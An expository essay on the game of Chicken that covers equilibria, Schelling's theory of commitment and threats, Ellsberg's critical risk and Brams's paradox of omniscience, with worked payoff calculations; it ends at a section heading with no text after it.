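# Threats, commitment and foreknowledge in the game of Chicken

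## The game of Chicken and how a maximising player reasons in it

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants to hold firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, use it to model standoffs, from quarrels over a right of way to confrontations between nuclear powers. Two questions about the game are harder than they look. The first is whether a player who always takes the option with the highest expected payoff, and who can predict how the opponent will reply, gains anything by making threats. The second is whether a player benefits from knowing what the opponent intends. A driver who learns for certain that the oncoming car will not turn can avoid a crash, but only by turning herself and losing the game.

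The game of Chicken is named after a contest between drivers. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959), in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, used the contest to attack the Cold War policy of "brinkmanship", a word he took from the American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. In Russell's description, two fast cars start towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle. Whoever leaves the line first hears the other driver shout "Chicken!" and becomes an object of contempt. If neither leaves it, they destroy each other. Russell complained that people call the game decadent when boys risk their own lives in it, yet credit the statesmen on their own side with wisdom and courage for risking the lives of hundreds of millions. A government cannot avoid the game by declining to play, because refusing to play against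 an insistent adversary amounts to swerving, as Georgiou (2015) points out in *Elements of Game Theory*.

### The payoffs

The two players are Row (she) and Column (he). Each chooses to swerve or go straight without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
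| **Row goes straight** | 4, 2 | x, x |

The letter x stands for the payoff of a crash. Any x below 2 makes the game Chicken, and x equals 1 unless stated otherwise. Georgiou uses the same numbers, with 1 for the crash, but only to rank the outcomes from worst to best. When probabilities are involved, the sizes of the payoffs matter too, and 1 is a mild figure for a head-on collision, so x = −10 will represent cases in which the crash is disastrous.

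The payoffs are utilities, which measure how much a player wants an outcome, everything considered. The 2 already includes a driver's shame at yielding, and her payoffs already include any pity she feels for the other driver. The two players' payoffs add up to 6 in each of the three outcomes without a crash, and only a crash lowers that total. So what one player gains by holding firm against a player who swerves is exactly what the other gives up.

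Chicken is related to a more famous game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which a prosecutor makes the same offer to two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both face only a token charge. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so two rational prisoners both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

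Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in the order of the two lowest payoffs. In both games, the highest payoff comes from being aggressive towards a player who gives way, and the second highest from mutual restraint. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual aggression ranks third and giving way to an aggressor ranks last, while Chicken reverses that order. In the table above, changing only x, from 1 to 2.5, turns one game into the other.

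That small change alters how a player responds to learning that the opponent will be aggressive. A prisoner confesses whether or not she learns that her accomplice will confess, but a driver who learns that the other car will go straight has to swerve. Aggression in Chicken can therefore benefit a player by making the opponent yield, provided the opponent believes it is coming. This is why threats and commitments can influence play in Chicken but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

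### Best replies and equilibria

To find the expected utility of an act, a player multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Let q be the probability, in Row's opinion, that Column will swerve. Her two options are then worth

- swerve: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q
- go straight: 4q + x(1 − q)

When x = 1, Row's expected value from going straight is 1 + 3q, where q is the probability that Column swerves. If she thinks he is 80% likely to swerve, going straight is worth 3.4 to her and swerving 2.8, so she should go straight. If she thinks he is only 20% likely to swerve, the values are 1.6 and 2.2, so she should swerve. The two options are equally good at q = 1/2. When x = −10, they are equally good at q = 12/13, so she should go straight only if she is more than about 92% sure that he will swerve.

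A player's best reply is the act with the highest expected utility, given what that player believes about the other. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

If both players swerve, either could have had 4 instead of 3 by going straight, so that cell of the table is not an equilibrium. Nor is the cell where both go straight, since either could have had 2 instead of x by swerving. The other two cells are equilibria, because neither player would gain by changing only their own move. When Row swerves and Column goes straight, she would fall from 2 to x by going straight, and he would fall from 4 to 3 by swerving. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

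An onlooker would probably recommend mutual swerving. Georgiou calls it the most conservative and "rational" outcome of a one-off round, because the worst result of swerving is 2, which is better than x, the worst result of going straight. But choosing by worst cases alone ignores how likely they are. A player who expects her opponent to follow this cautious rule does better by going straight, so the rule works against an opponent who follows it predictably.

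The third equilibrium involves chance. Suppose that each player swerves with some probability and goes straight otherwise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Row will be content to leave her choice to chance only if neither act is better for her than the other. The condition is

2 + q = 4q + x(1 − q), which gives q = (2 − x)/(3 − x).

If Column swerves with this probability, Row is indifferent between the two acts. The game is symmetrical, so Column is also indifferent when Row swerves with the same probability. These two strategies therefore form an equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff is 2 + q, which equals 3 − 1/(3 − x), and the cars collide with probability 1/(3 − x)².

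| Crash payoff x | Each swerves with probability | Worth to each player | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1 in 4 |
| −10 | 12/13 | about 2.92 | 1 in 169 |

Counterintuitively, the rows show that making the crash far worse leaves both players better off in this equilibrium, because they swerve so much more often that the drop in crashes outweighs the added harm of each one. Still, each player's expected payoff never reaches 3. Two players would average 3 each if they tossed a coin in public to settle who yields and kept to the result, because they would never crash.

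### Why maximising does not settle what to do

Row needs a belief about what Column will do before she can choose how to drive by maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that games call for no special kind of rationality. In his view, other agents' acts are facts about an uncertain world, just as natural disasters are, and a player has degrees of belief about them as about anything else. That seems right, but it leaves open how Row should form her beliefs about Column when he is also forming beliefs about her.

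When x = 1, Row should swerve if she thinks Column is less than 50% likely to swerve. Column, also a maximiser, will swerve if he thinks Row is less than 50% likely to. So Row needs an opinion about Column's opinion of her, which depends on his opinion about her opinion of him, and so on without end. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a regress of this kind for two friends who want to turn up at the same party, and finds the same puzzle in Chicken. Either choice is defensible given suitable beliefs about the opponent, but it is unclear how a player could arrive at those beliefs by reasoning alone.

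When x = −10, the regress does not stop if Row takes the natural step of pleading ignorance and putting the chance that Column swerves at one half. At even odds, swerving is worth 2.5 to her and going straight is worth −3, so she swerves. But Column has the same evidence and can reason the same way, and so swerve too. Once Row notices this, she should be nearly certain that he will swerve, so she should go straight. Column can notice this as well, so the regress continues.

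The notion of equilibrium does not settle what each player should believe the other will do, because Chicken has three equilibria. Nor is it obvious that rational players will reach any of them. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, it is not enough for the payoffs and both players' rationality to be common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Each player must also be able to replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its conclusion, or have learned from earlier rounds how the other tends to play. Otherwise, Row can be confident that Column will yield while Column is confident that Row will, and they crash even though neither has made a mistake in maximising expected utility.

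If both players can replicate each other's reasoning, and nothing distinguishes their positions, their reasoning ought to lead them to the same strategy. Only the mixed equilibrium has that form. But it gives Row little reason to choose any particular strategy, because as long as Column's probability of swerving stays the same, she does equally well by swerving for certain, going straight for certain, or mixing the two. Partly for this reason, theorists disagree about what mixed strategies are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two readings. On the first, the players choose with a randomising device. On the second, the probabilities describe the opponent's uncertainty about a choice that the player makes in the ordinary way, so the 12/13 is Row's degree of confidence that Column will swerve, and Column himself may have no doubt about what he will do.

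### Knowing a move, a policy or a type

The value of information to a player is her expected payoff with it minus her expected payoff without it. Suppose that x = 1 and that Column swerves half the time, whatever Row does. Without knowing Column's choice, Row expects 2.5 from either act. If she learns his choice before making her own, she gets 4 when he swerves and 2 when he does not, an average of 3, so the information is worth 0.5 to her. This assumes that Column behaves the same way once Row is better informed, which he may not.

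"Knowing what the opponent will do" can also mean several things, and the answer to the second opening question depends on which one is meant.

The narrowest kind of foreknowledge is knowledge of the other player's *move*, such as that Column will go straight in this round. Row treats that move as settled and makes her best reply, which is to swerve, for a payoff of 2.

A *policy* is a rule for what an agent will do in each situation it might face. Suppose Column can see Row's choice before he makes his own, and his policy is to give the best reply to whatever he sees. Row can know this policy without knowing his move, because his move isn't determined until she makes hers. Knowing the policy, she goes straight, he swerves, and she gets 4. Had his policy been to go straight whatever he saw, she could have got no more than 2. If Row swerves and Column goes straight, an observer cannot tell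 which of the two policies he was following. The difference matters to Row, because only under the first would she have won by going straight.

A player's *type* is the set of features, such as preferences or a prior commitment, that determine how the player behaves and that the other player may be unable to see. The term goes back to the economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, who wanted to analyse games in which the players do not know each other's payoffs. Such players face a regress, because Row must guess Column's payoffs, then what Column guesses about hers, then what he thinks she guesses about his, and so on. To avoid this, Harsanyi imagined that a lottery with odds known to both players first assigns each of them a type, and that each then learns only their own. He also warned against confusing a lack of information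 about the rules of the game, including the players' payoffs, with a lack of information about the moves in a game whose rules are known. Uncertainty about type is of the first kind.

Knowing an opponent's type does not always reveal his move. If Row learns that Column is a maximiser with the payoffs in the table, who like her must choose without seeing the other's move, she faces the same regress as before. But if he is a *committed type*, a player who goes straight whatever the other does, knowing his type tells her his policy and therefore his move, and she has to swerve. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Bob, who is insane and will go straight whatever the consequences. Bob wins against an opponent who maximises expected utility and knows about his insanity. The paper also repeats a Cold War rumour that the CIA leaked false reports of the American president's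 alcoholism to the Russians, while the KGB forged medical records to suggest that Leonid Brezhnev was senile. If the story is true, each side hoped the other would believe that its leader would answer a nuclear strike even when he had nothing left to gain.

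## When a threat pays against an opponent who replies to it

Bob wins at Chicken because he is insane and his opponent knows it. A sane driver can also win by visibly giving up the option to swerve. In the best-known version of this trick, Row pulls off her steering wheel while the cars are still far apart and throws it out of the window where Column can see it. Her car will now go straight whatever he does. Column can swerve for 2 or crash for 1, so he swerves, and Row gets 4.

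The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this paradox in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). His central claim was that a person's power over an adversary may depend on their power to bind themselves. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and that he then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

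His main example is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, when the seller knows both figures. If he just says he will not pay more than $16,000, the seller will not believe him, because he obviously would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He will therefore no longer pay more than $16,000, and the seller can accept that price or lose the sale.

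Row could do the same in Chicken without dismantling her car, by arranging to forfeit k units if she swerves. If Column goes straight, swerving is then worth 2 − k to her and crashing is worth x, so she will hold her course only if k is greater than 2 − x. The forfeit must exceed 1 when x = 1, and 12 when x = −10. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes commitments in general as a player visibly and irreversibly lowering some of her own payoffs. Row never has to forfeit anything if k is large enough and Column knows about it, but if k is too small, Column can ignore it and Row loses more when she yields.

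### What a commitment needs in order to work

A commitment has to be irrevocable. If Row keeps a spare steering wheel under the seat and Column knows it, he can go straight, confident that she will fit it in time. Contracts are often easier to undo than they look. Schelling points out that the seller in the house sale can visit the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer from the bet. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The buyer can make this more expensive by betting with many people. Nobody can release a driver who is going too fast to stop. Schelling borrows the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law for the final moment at which somebody could still have prevented a collision, and the purpose of a commitment is to leave that chance with the other party.

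The other party also has to know about the commitment while he can still act on it. If Column doesn't see Row throw her steering wheel out of the window, she has given up her ability to swerve and gained nothing. If he is going straight, she gets 1 instead of 2. Telling him may not be enough, since a driver who still had her wheel would say the same thing. Schelling observes that a person can post a signed cheque but cannot prove over the telephone that its signature is genuine. Some commitments are similarly useless unless the opponent can see them himself.

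Finally, Column must be both able and inclined to make his best reply. He may be drunk, or he may have thrown out his own wheel before he looked up. Against such a driver, Row's commitment turns a loss into a crash. Suppose she expects Column to go straight unless a commitment stops him, so that without one she will have to settle for 2. If s is the probability that he will not respond to her commitment, making it is worth

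4(1 − s) + xs.

When x = 1, this is better than 2 as long as s is below 2/3. When x = −10, s has to be below 1/7. A more destructive crash makes commitment a worse gamble for Row when the other driver may not be paying attention, and it gives her no extra power over a driver who is, because he would swerve to avoid even a mild crash.

Commitment works in Chicken because both players want to avoid a crash. Where one player's gain is always the other's loss, revealing a plan mostly helps the opponent to exploit it. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) studies a contest in which two players divide limited resources among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. One player may first publicly and irreversibly place resources on some of the battlefields, and the opponent must then either match them and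 take the battlefield or withdraw from it. When both players value the battlefields alike, the player with fewer resources never gains by committing in advance. The stronger player sometimes does, but only by placing more on a battlefield than the opponent has in total. When the players value the battlefields differently, their interests are no longer exactly opposed, and even the weaker player can gain by committing resources to a battlefield that the opponent cares less about.

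### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling treats an unconditional commitment, such as Row throwing out her steering wheel, as a way of getting the first move. He treats a threat as a commitment to a strategy for the second move, which settles how she will respond to what someone else does. Row has no use for a conditional threat in Chicken, because moving first already brings her 4, the highest payoff in the game. A blackmailer needs his threat to be conditional, because a victim who will be harmed either way has no reason to pay.

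In Schelling's sense, a person makes a threat when she says she will do something that, when the time comes, she would plainly prefer not to do. This excludes much of what people ordinarily call threats. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police usually has good reason to call them if he stays, so Schelling calls this a *warning*. It gives the trespasser true information about her incentives, and both people may be better off for it, since he can leave before the police arrive. If she says she will shoot him, and would much rather not, she is making a threat.

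A *promise* is a commitment that the other person welcomes and can hold the promiser to. People need to be able to make promises. Schelling gives the example of a corporation's "right" to be sued, which allows it to borrow money or sign contracts. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to identify him. The kidnapper can't safely release the prisoner unless the prisoner can make that oath binding.

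Most threats contain a promise, because the victim has to believe that complying will spare him. A government cannot bring spies out of hiding by vowing to hunt them down unless it also offers immunity to those who come forward. The threatener must also be able to tell whether the victim has complied. Making ballot secrecy mandatory protects voters from intimidation because they cannot prove how they voted, so no one can punish or spare them based on their votes.

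A promise that works has to be kept, at some loss to the promiser, so promising more than necessary is wasteful. Someone who makes a threat loses by it only if it fails and has to be carried out.

### A threat worked through

Suppose A (she) demands 2 units from B (he) and says she will punish him if he refuses. B chooses first. If he refuses, A chooses between punishing him and relenting.

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
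|---|---|---|
| B pays | 2 | −2 |
| B refuses and A punishes | −1 | −5 |
| B refuses and A relents | 0 | 0 |

We can work out what maximising players will do by starting with the last choice and working back, a method called backward induction. If B refuses, A gets −1 from punishing him and 0 from relenting, so she relents. B can foresee this, so he compares −2 for paying with 0 for refusing, and he refuses. Unless A can bind herself, she gains nothing from her threat, even though punishment would hurt B five times as much as it would hurt her.

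The game has a Nash equilibrium in which B pays. If A's strategy is to punish a refusal, B's best reply is to pay, and since he pays, A never has to punish him and has no reason to change her strategy. But she would abandon it if B refused. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to be in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they never expect to reach. A's threat fails that standard. The Effective Altruism Foundation draws the same conclusion about a threat game of this form in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems.

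People do not always behave as backward induction predicts. The Effective Altruism Foundation cites experiments on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people typically refuse offers they consider unfair. Unlike A, they give up money to punish the other player. This may mean that they care about more than money, in which case the payoffs in the experiment do not fully describe their preferences.

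Now suppose A arranges in advance to forfeit 1.5 units if B refuses and she relents. After a refusal, she would get −1.5 by relenting and −1 by punishing, so she would punish. If B knows this, he expects −2 from paying and −5 from refusing, so he pays. A gets 2, without having to forfeit anything or punish B. If the forfeit were only 0.5 units, she would still relent after a refusal, so B would still refuse, and A would end up 0.5 units worse off than without the arrangement.

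A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, as long as the target is sure that the threatener will have to do it. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa took roughly the opposite view in their textbook *Games and Decisions*, where they summed up a threat in the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." Schelling disagreed, and imagined a man at breakfast who threatens to blow his brains out all over his companion's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If the companion knows that the man has left himself no choice, the threat works as well as a threat to throw scrambled eggs. Similarly, if A would lose 100 units instead of 1 by punishing B, B would still give in, provided he was sure that she would have to punish him.

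But the threatener's own loss from carrying out the punishment does matter in practice. It determines how large a forfeit she needs and how much she loses if the threat fails. She may not be able to find a large enough forfeit. If A can stake at most 3 units, she cannot credibly threaten a punishment that would make her lose more than 3.

A can also make punishment credible without a forfeit, by handing the decision to an agent who would rather punish than relent. According to Schelling, this is why extortionists employ thugs and sadists. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Some threats are credible without any preparation. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* cites Churchill's statement that the British would fight on the beaches. Nobody supposed that he had stayed up all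 night working out whether that was the right policy. Britain's declaration of war over the German attack on Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy rather than reflex.

### Nash's enforced threats

In his 1953 paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, John Nash worked out what threats are worth when somebody enforces them. In his model, each player first chooses a threat. The players then learn each other's threats and state their demands. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, both must carry out their threats.

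In this model, A is in a weaker position than someone who can bind herself to a take-it-or-leave-it demand. As Schelling explains, the threat in Nash's model changes what both players will get if they fail to agree, and so changes the terms on which they can be expected to agree, but the threatener doesn't insist on a particular outcome. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without one. Suppose B can pay A any amount t, which is worth t to her and −t to him. If A will punish B when they fail to agree, her gain from an agreement is t + 1 and his is 5 − t. The product (t + 1)(5 − t) is greatest when t = 2, so B pays 2. If A would relent instead, the same calculation would give a payment of zero.

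More generally, if A loses a from the punishment and B loses a larger amount b, the payment in Nash's solution is (b − a)/2. The relative harm therefore matters when both players can make demands. If only A could make a demand, and she could bind herself to punish B for refusing it, she could ask for anything less than 5, and her own loss would not matter.

Nash's model gives the value of A's threat if she can bind herself to it, but Nash did not try to explain how a player comes to be bound. Economists came to see this as a serious omission. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the economist Reinhard Selten remarked in 1964 that the cooperative approach to game theory had assumed away the problems of commitment that Schelling raised. Selten went on to develop the theory of sequential games, in which a threat counts only if the player would have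 reason to carry it out.

### How likely punishment has to look

B may not be sure whether A has bound herself. If he assigns probability π to being punished for refusing, then refusing is worth −5π to him and paying is worth −2. He does better to pay if π is greater than 2/5, so A only needs to convince him that punishment is more than 40% likely.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst of nuclear strategy who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called this threshold the *critical risk*. He developed the idea in public lectures in Boston in 1959. The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, illustrates it with a robbery that Ellsberg used in the first lecture. In December 1958 a woman handed a New York bank teller a note claiming that she had a glass of acid and two armed accomplices. A water glass of colourless liquid stood on the ledge. The teller gave her $3,420.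 Casselman supposes that handing over the money does the teller 20 units of damage, while resisting does none if the woman is bluffing and 100 if she is not. The critical risk is therefore 20/100, or one in five, so the teller can be right to pay even if the glass probably holds water.

The critical risk is B's loss from complying divided by his loss from being punished, both measured against what he would have if he refused and went unpunished. A can lower it by asking for less. If she demanded 1 unit instead of 2, B should comply whenever he thought punishment more than 20% likely. She can also lower it by threatening a worse punishment. If B stood to lose 20 units, the critical risk for the original demand would fall to 10%. But a very severe threat may be harder to believe. Schelling notes that a threat of atomic destruction for small misdemeanours would fail if its target considered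 it too awful to be real.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the published version of one of the lectures, lists four ways to make a threat plausible even though carrying it out would hurt the threatener. She can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or appear irrational, if necessary by being irrational. The first two change what she will do, and the others can work just by changing what the victim believes. Because these beliefs are subjective, Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot reduce to rules.

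### Threatening a risk

Since B will pay to avoid any risk above 40%, A does not have to bind herself to certain punishment. She could commit herself to a lottery that gives him, say, a 41% chance of being punished if he refuses. That would be pointless if her threats always worked, because she would never have to carry them out. But B may have misunderstood the threat, or A may have misjudged his preferences. Suppose that for reasons like these a threat fails with probability f, however severe it is. If A threatens certain punishment, she expects

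2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f,

which is positive only if f is below 2/3. If she threatens a punishment that is just over 40% likely, each failure costs her only about 0.4 on average, and she expects roughly 2 − 2.4f. This is positive as long as f is below about 5/6. The smaller threat is just as persuasive to a B who understands it, and it costs A less when he does not.

This analysis follows Schelling, who warns that it depends on large and small threats being equally likely to fail. They would be if some burglars stole for money and gave up at a known level of risk, while the rest stole for fun and could not be deterred. If burglars instead varied gradually in how much risk they would tolerate, a larger threat would deter more of them, and A would have to weigh that against what A would lose if the threat failed.

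Schelling's more famous proposal, "the threat that leaves something to chance", is for a threatener who will not be able to bring herself to punish. Ordinarily, if A says only that she *may* punish B, she admits that she will still have a choice, and B can predict that she will relent. Saying "may" does not weaken the threat if the punishment is partly outside her control. During the Cold War, a government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war could still let a crisis escalate until an accident, a false alarm or a panicking officer might start one.

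Schelling gives a smaller example, in which a hitchhiker pulls a gun on the driver who picked him up. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver need not be willing to crash on purpose, since the speed itself creates a risk of crashing. Schelling points out that the tactic works only if the danger rises gradually. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to leave the road at exactly 60, the driver would never reach 60, and the hitchhiker would know it. Unlike an ordinary threat, the tactic also carries the risk that the car will crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply.

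Suppose that A, in the worked example, cannot bind herself but can start a process that has a 5% chance each minute of setting off the punishment by itself, and that she can stop it whenever she likes. Running it for one minute lowers her expected payoff by 0.05 units. If there is even a 3% chance that B will give in during that minute, starting the process gives her a higher expected payoff than giving up. So a maximiser who would never punish B outright may well be willing to run some risk of the punishment happening.

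B, however, can wait out a short period of danger, because one minute lowers his expected payoff by only a quarter of a unit, far less than the 2 units A demands. Conceding at once is better for him only if he expects A to keep the process going for ten minutes or more, which would bring the total risk to just above 40%. He must now judge how long A would go on taking risks, rather than whether she would punish him. She may find it easier to convince him that she would continue, because each further minute lowers her own expected payoff so little.

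### What a threatener gains by prediction

So far A has known how B would reply to a binding threat, or has taken her chances. Suppose instead that she meets many targets, and that a share s of them never pay, whatever the threat. The others pay if they know that she must punish a refusal. If she can't tell the two groups apart and makes a binding threat against everyone, her average payoff is

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s.

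Threatening everyone is therefore worthwhile only if s is below 2/3. If she can predict each target's reply perfectly before she commits, she threatens only those who will pay and gets an average of 2(1 − s).

| Share who never pay | Threatening everyone | Threatening only those who will pay | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
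| 90% | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the value of prediction is 0.2 because a threatener without foresight would threaten nobody and get 0. Prediction is most valuable when s = 2/3, where she would otherwise be unsure whether to make threats.

The same reasoning applies to throwing out the steering wheel. If x = −10 and Row would otherwise yield, committing herself without predicting the reply is worthwhile only if fewer than one driver in seven will fail to reply. With perfect foresight, she can commit herself against the drivers who will swerve and yield to the rest. Her average is then 4(1 − s) + 2s, which is never below 2. The answer to the first opening question is therefore yes for a player who can bind herself, maximises expected payoff and predicts her opponent's reply. She gains by threatening whenever she meets someone who will give way.

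A's predictions can help her even if they are imperfect. Suppose that she is right about each target with probability p, and threatens only those she expects to pay. Her average payoff is 2p(1 − s) − (1 − p)s. If half of the targets never pay (s = 1/2), following her predictions is better than threatening everyone as long as p is above 2/3. If only a fifth never pay (s = 1/5), p has to be above about 89%. When p is lower than this, she would do better to threaten everyone, because following her predictions would make her pass over too many targets who would have paid.

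These calculations treat s as fixed, but a predictor's targets may respond to her methods. She leaves people alone if she foresees that they will refuse, which gives everyone else a reason to adopt a policy of refusing.

Predicting the reply does not help a threatener who cannot bind herself. Prediction saves a threatener from having to punish people who refuse, but she would not punish them anyway. Targets who know her payoffs will refuse whether or not she foresees it. A few who know less about her might fall for a bluff, but she does not need to identify them in advance, because she loses nothing in this game by trying the bluff on everyone and relenting whenever it fails.

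## What happens to a player who can foresee the other's move

In the last examples, A used foresight to decide whom to threaten. Suppose now that Row makes no threats or commitments, but can foresee, in time to choose her own course, whether Column will swerve or go straight. This ability makes her lose if Column knows she has it.

Column reasons that if he swerves, Row will foresee it and go straight, because 4 is better for her than 3, and he will get 2. If he goes straight, she will foresee that too and swerve, because 2 is better for her than a crash, and he will get 4. So he goes straight and she swerves, which leaves her with 2 to his 4 even though she forecast his move correctly and chose her best reply.

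Row foresees Column's move and, as a maximiser, makes her best reply to it. Column knows this, so he can drive straight and expect her to swerve. He gains as much as a driver who throws out his steering wheel, without having to bind himself. In Chicken, knowing the other player's policy is more valuable than knowing their move.

In *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, the political scientist Steven Brams (2007) asks how a being with supernatural powers would act differently from an ordinary person. The problem takes its name from the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. Brams counts 78 different games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, a player's omniscience gives her opponent his best outcome and leaves her with a worse one. In two more, the opponent gets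 only his second-best outcome but still does better than she does, and both miss an outcome they would have preferred.

Row's ability to foresee Column's move puts Row at a disadvantage only if Column knows about it. Neither player in Chicken has a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the other player does, so Column can confidently go straight only if he knows that Row will foresee this and swerve.

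### Secret and known foresight

When x = 1, Row expects 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium without foresight. If she acquires foresight secretly, Column still swerves half the time and her average rises to 3, as it did in the earlier example when she learned his choice. If he finds out that she has foresight, he always goes straight and she gets 2.

| Row's expected payoff | x = 1 | x = −10 |
|---|---|---|
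| No foresight, mixed equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.92 |
| Foresight that Column does not know about | 3 | 3.85 |
| Foresight that Column knows about | 2 | 2 |

If Column swerves with probability q in the mixed equilibrium, Row's expected payoff is 2 + q without foresight, 2 + 2q with secret foresight and 2 with foresight that Column knows about. Secret foresight therefore raises her expected payoff by q, and known foresight lowers it by the same amount. The worse the crash, the more often Column swerves, and the more Row loses if he learns that she can foresee his move.

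Row is harmed by what Column believes about her replies, not by the information itself. Suppose that Row cannot foresee anything but Column thinks she can. He still goes straight. If she realises what he believes, she swerves and gets 2, and if she doesn't, she may crash. A false reputation for foresight is therefore at least as bad for Row as a true one.

The baseline for these figures is the mixed equilibrium. Known foresight would not change Row's payoff if she was going to yield anyway, but it would lower her payoff from 4 to 2 if Column was going to yield.

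The same thing happens in a bargaining game that Slepnev described in 2011 and Soares and Fallenstein retold in 2015, in a version quoted by the online post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human knows little about how the agent works except that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so he writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

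Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that more predictive power could harm an agent. But the human only needed to know that the agent would predict his number and reply to it, not to match its predictive power. In the comments on the post, one reader notes that the result would be the same if a player showed his number and left the room. Another says that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. A third fairly objects that a rock cannot win because it has no preferences, though the driver facing it still has to swerve.

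### Ways out of the paradox

Brams avoids the paradox by changing the rules. In his "theory of moves", the players' first choices only set a starting point. The players can then take turns switching between swerving and going straight, and they look ahead to where a series of switches would end.

Suppose Row has swerved and Column has gone straight, so she has 2 and he has 4. If she switches to going straight, both have 1. Column then does better to swerve, which gives him 2 and Row 4. Because Column can foresee this, he does better to swerve at once, while he can still get 3. Once both have swerved, neither wants to switch. If Row went straight, Column would go straight too, and she would have to swerve again and finish with 2.

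This reasoning applies only if the players can back out of a collision. Two governments may be able to do so in the first stage of a conflict, but two drivers in a head-on crash cannot. The reasoning also depends on the rule of taking turns, because each player would like the other to end the collision, and the rule puts that burden on the player who did not cause it. Brams himself found a second paradox, which affects six games. In those games, further moves may not help the omniscient player.

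In *Game theory and omniscience*, the philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023) replies that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where the players choose once and the outcome is final. This seems right. Brams shows that an omniscient player can do well in a longer game that starts from the same four outcomes, but Row still loses the original game.

Another possible escape is to give both players foresight. Brams had used prediction by both sides to make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each prisoner will stay silent only when he foresees that the other will, neither can gain by confessing. In Chicken, two drivers who similarly swerved only if they foresaw the other swerving could each get a payoff of 3. But neither would be making his best reply, which is to go straight when the other swerves. If both drivers have perfect foresight and do make their best replies, one goes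 straight and the other swerves, but their foresight doesn't determine which one swerves.

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) developed a theory of games in which players take turns and foresee each other's moves. Each player assumes that if they were to choose differently, the others would have foreseen it and acted differently beforehand. In one example, Peter first decides whether to trust Mary. If he declines, both get 0. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction, Mary would cheat, so Peter declines. But if Peter can foresee her choice, Mary reasons that he would have declined if she were going to cheat, leaving her with 0. She therefore cooperates, and he trusts her. Fourny and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind without ties has exactly one such equilibrium,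 and that no other outcome is better for both players.

Their theory does not help Row, however, if Column moves first. He goes straight and she swerves, just as backward induction predicts. If Column foresaw Row going straight in reply, he would swerve to avoid the crash, so the game cannot end in a crash. The only possible outcome if he goes straight is therefore that Row swerves, which gives him 4, more than he could get by swerving. To do better, Row would have to be an agent who sometimes declines to make her best reply.

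### When forecasts are sometimes wrong

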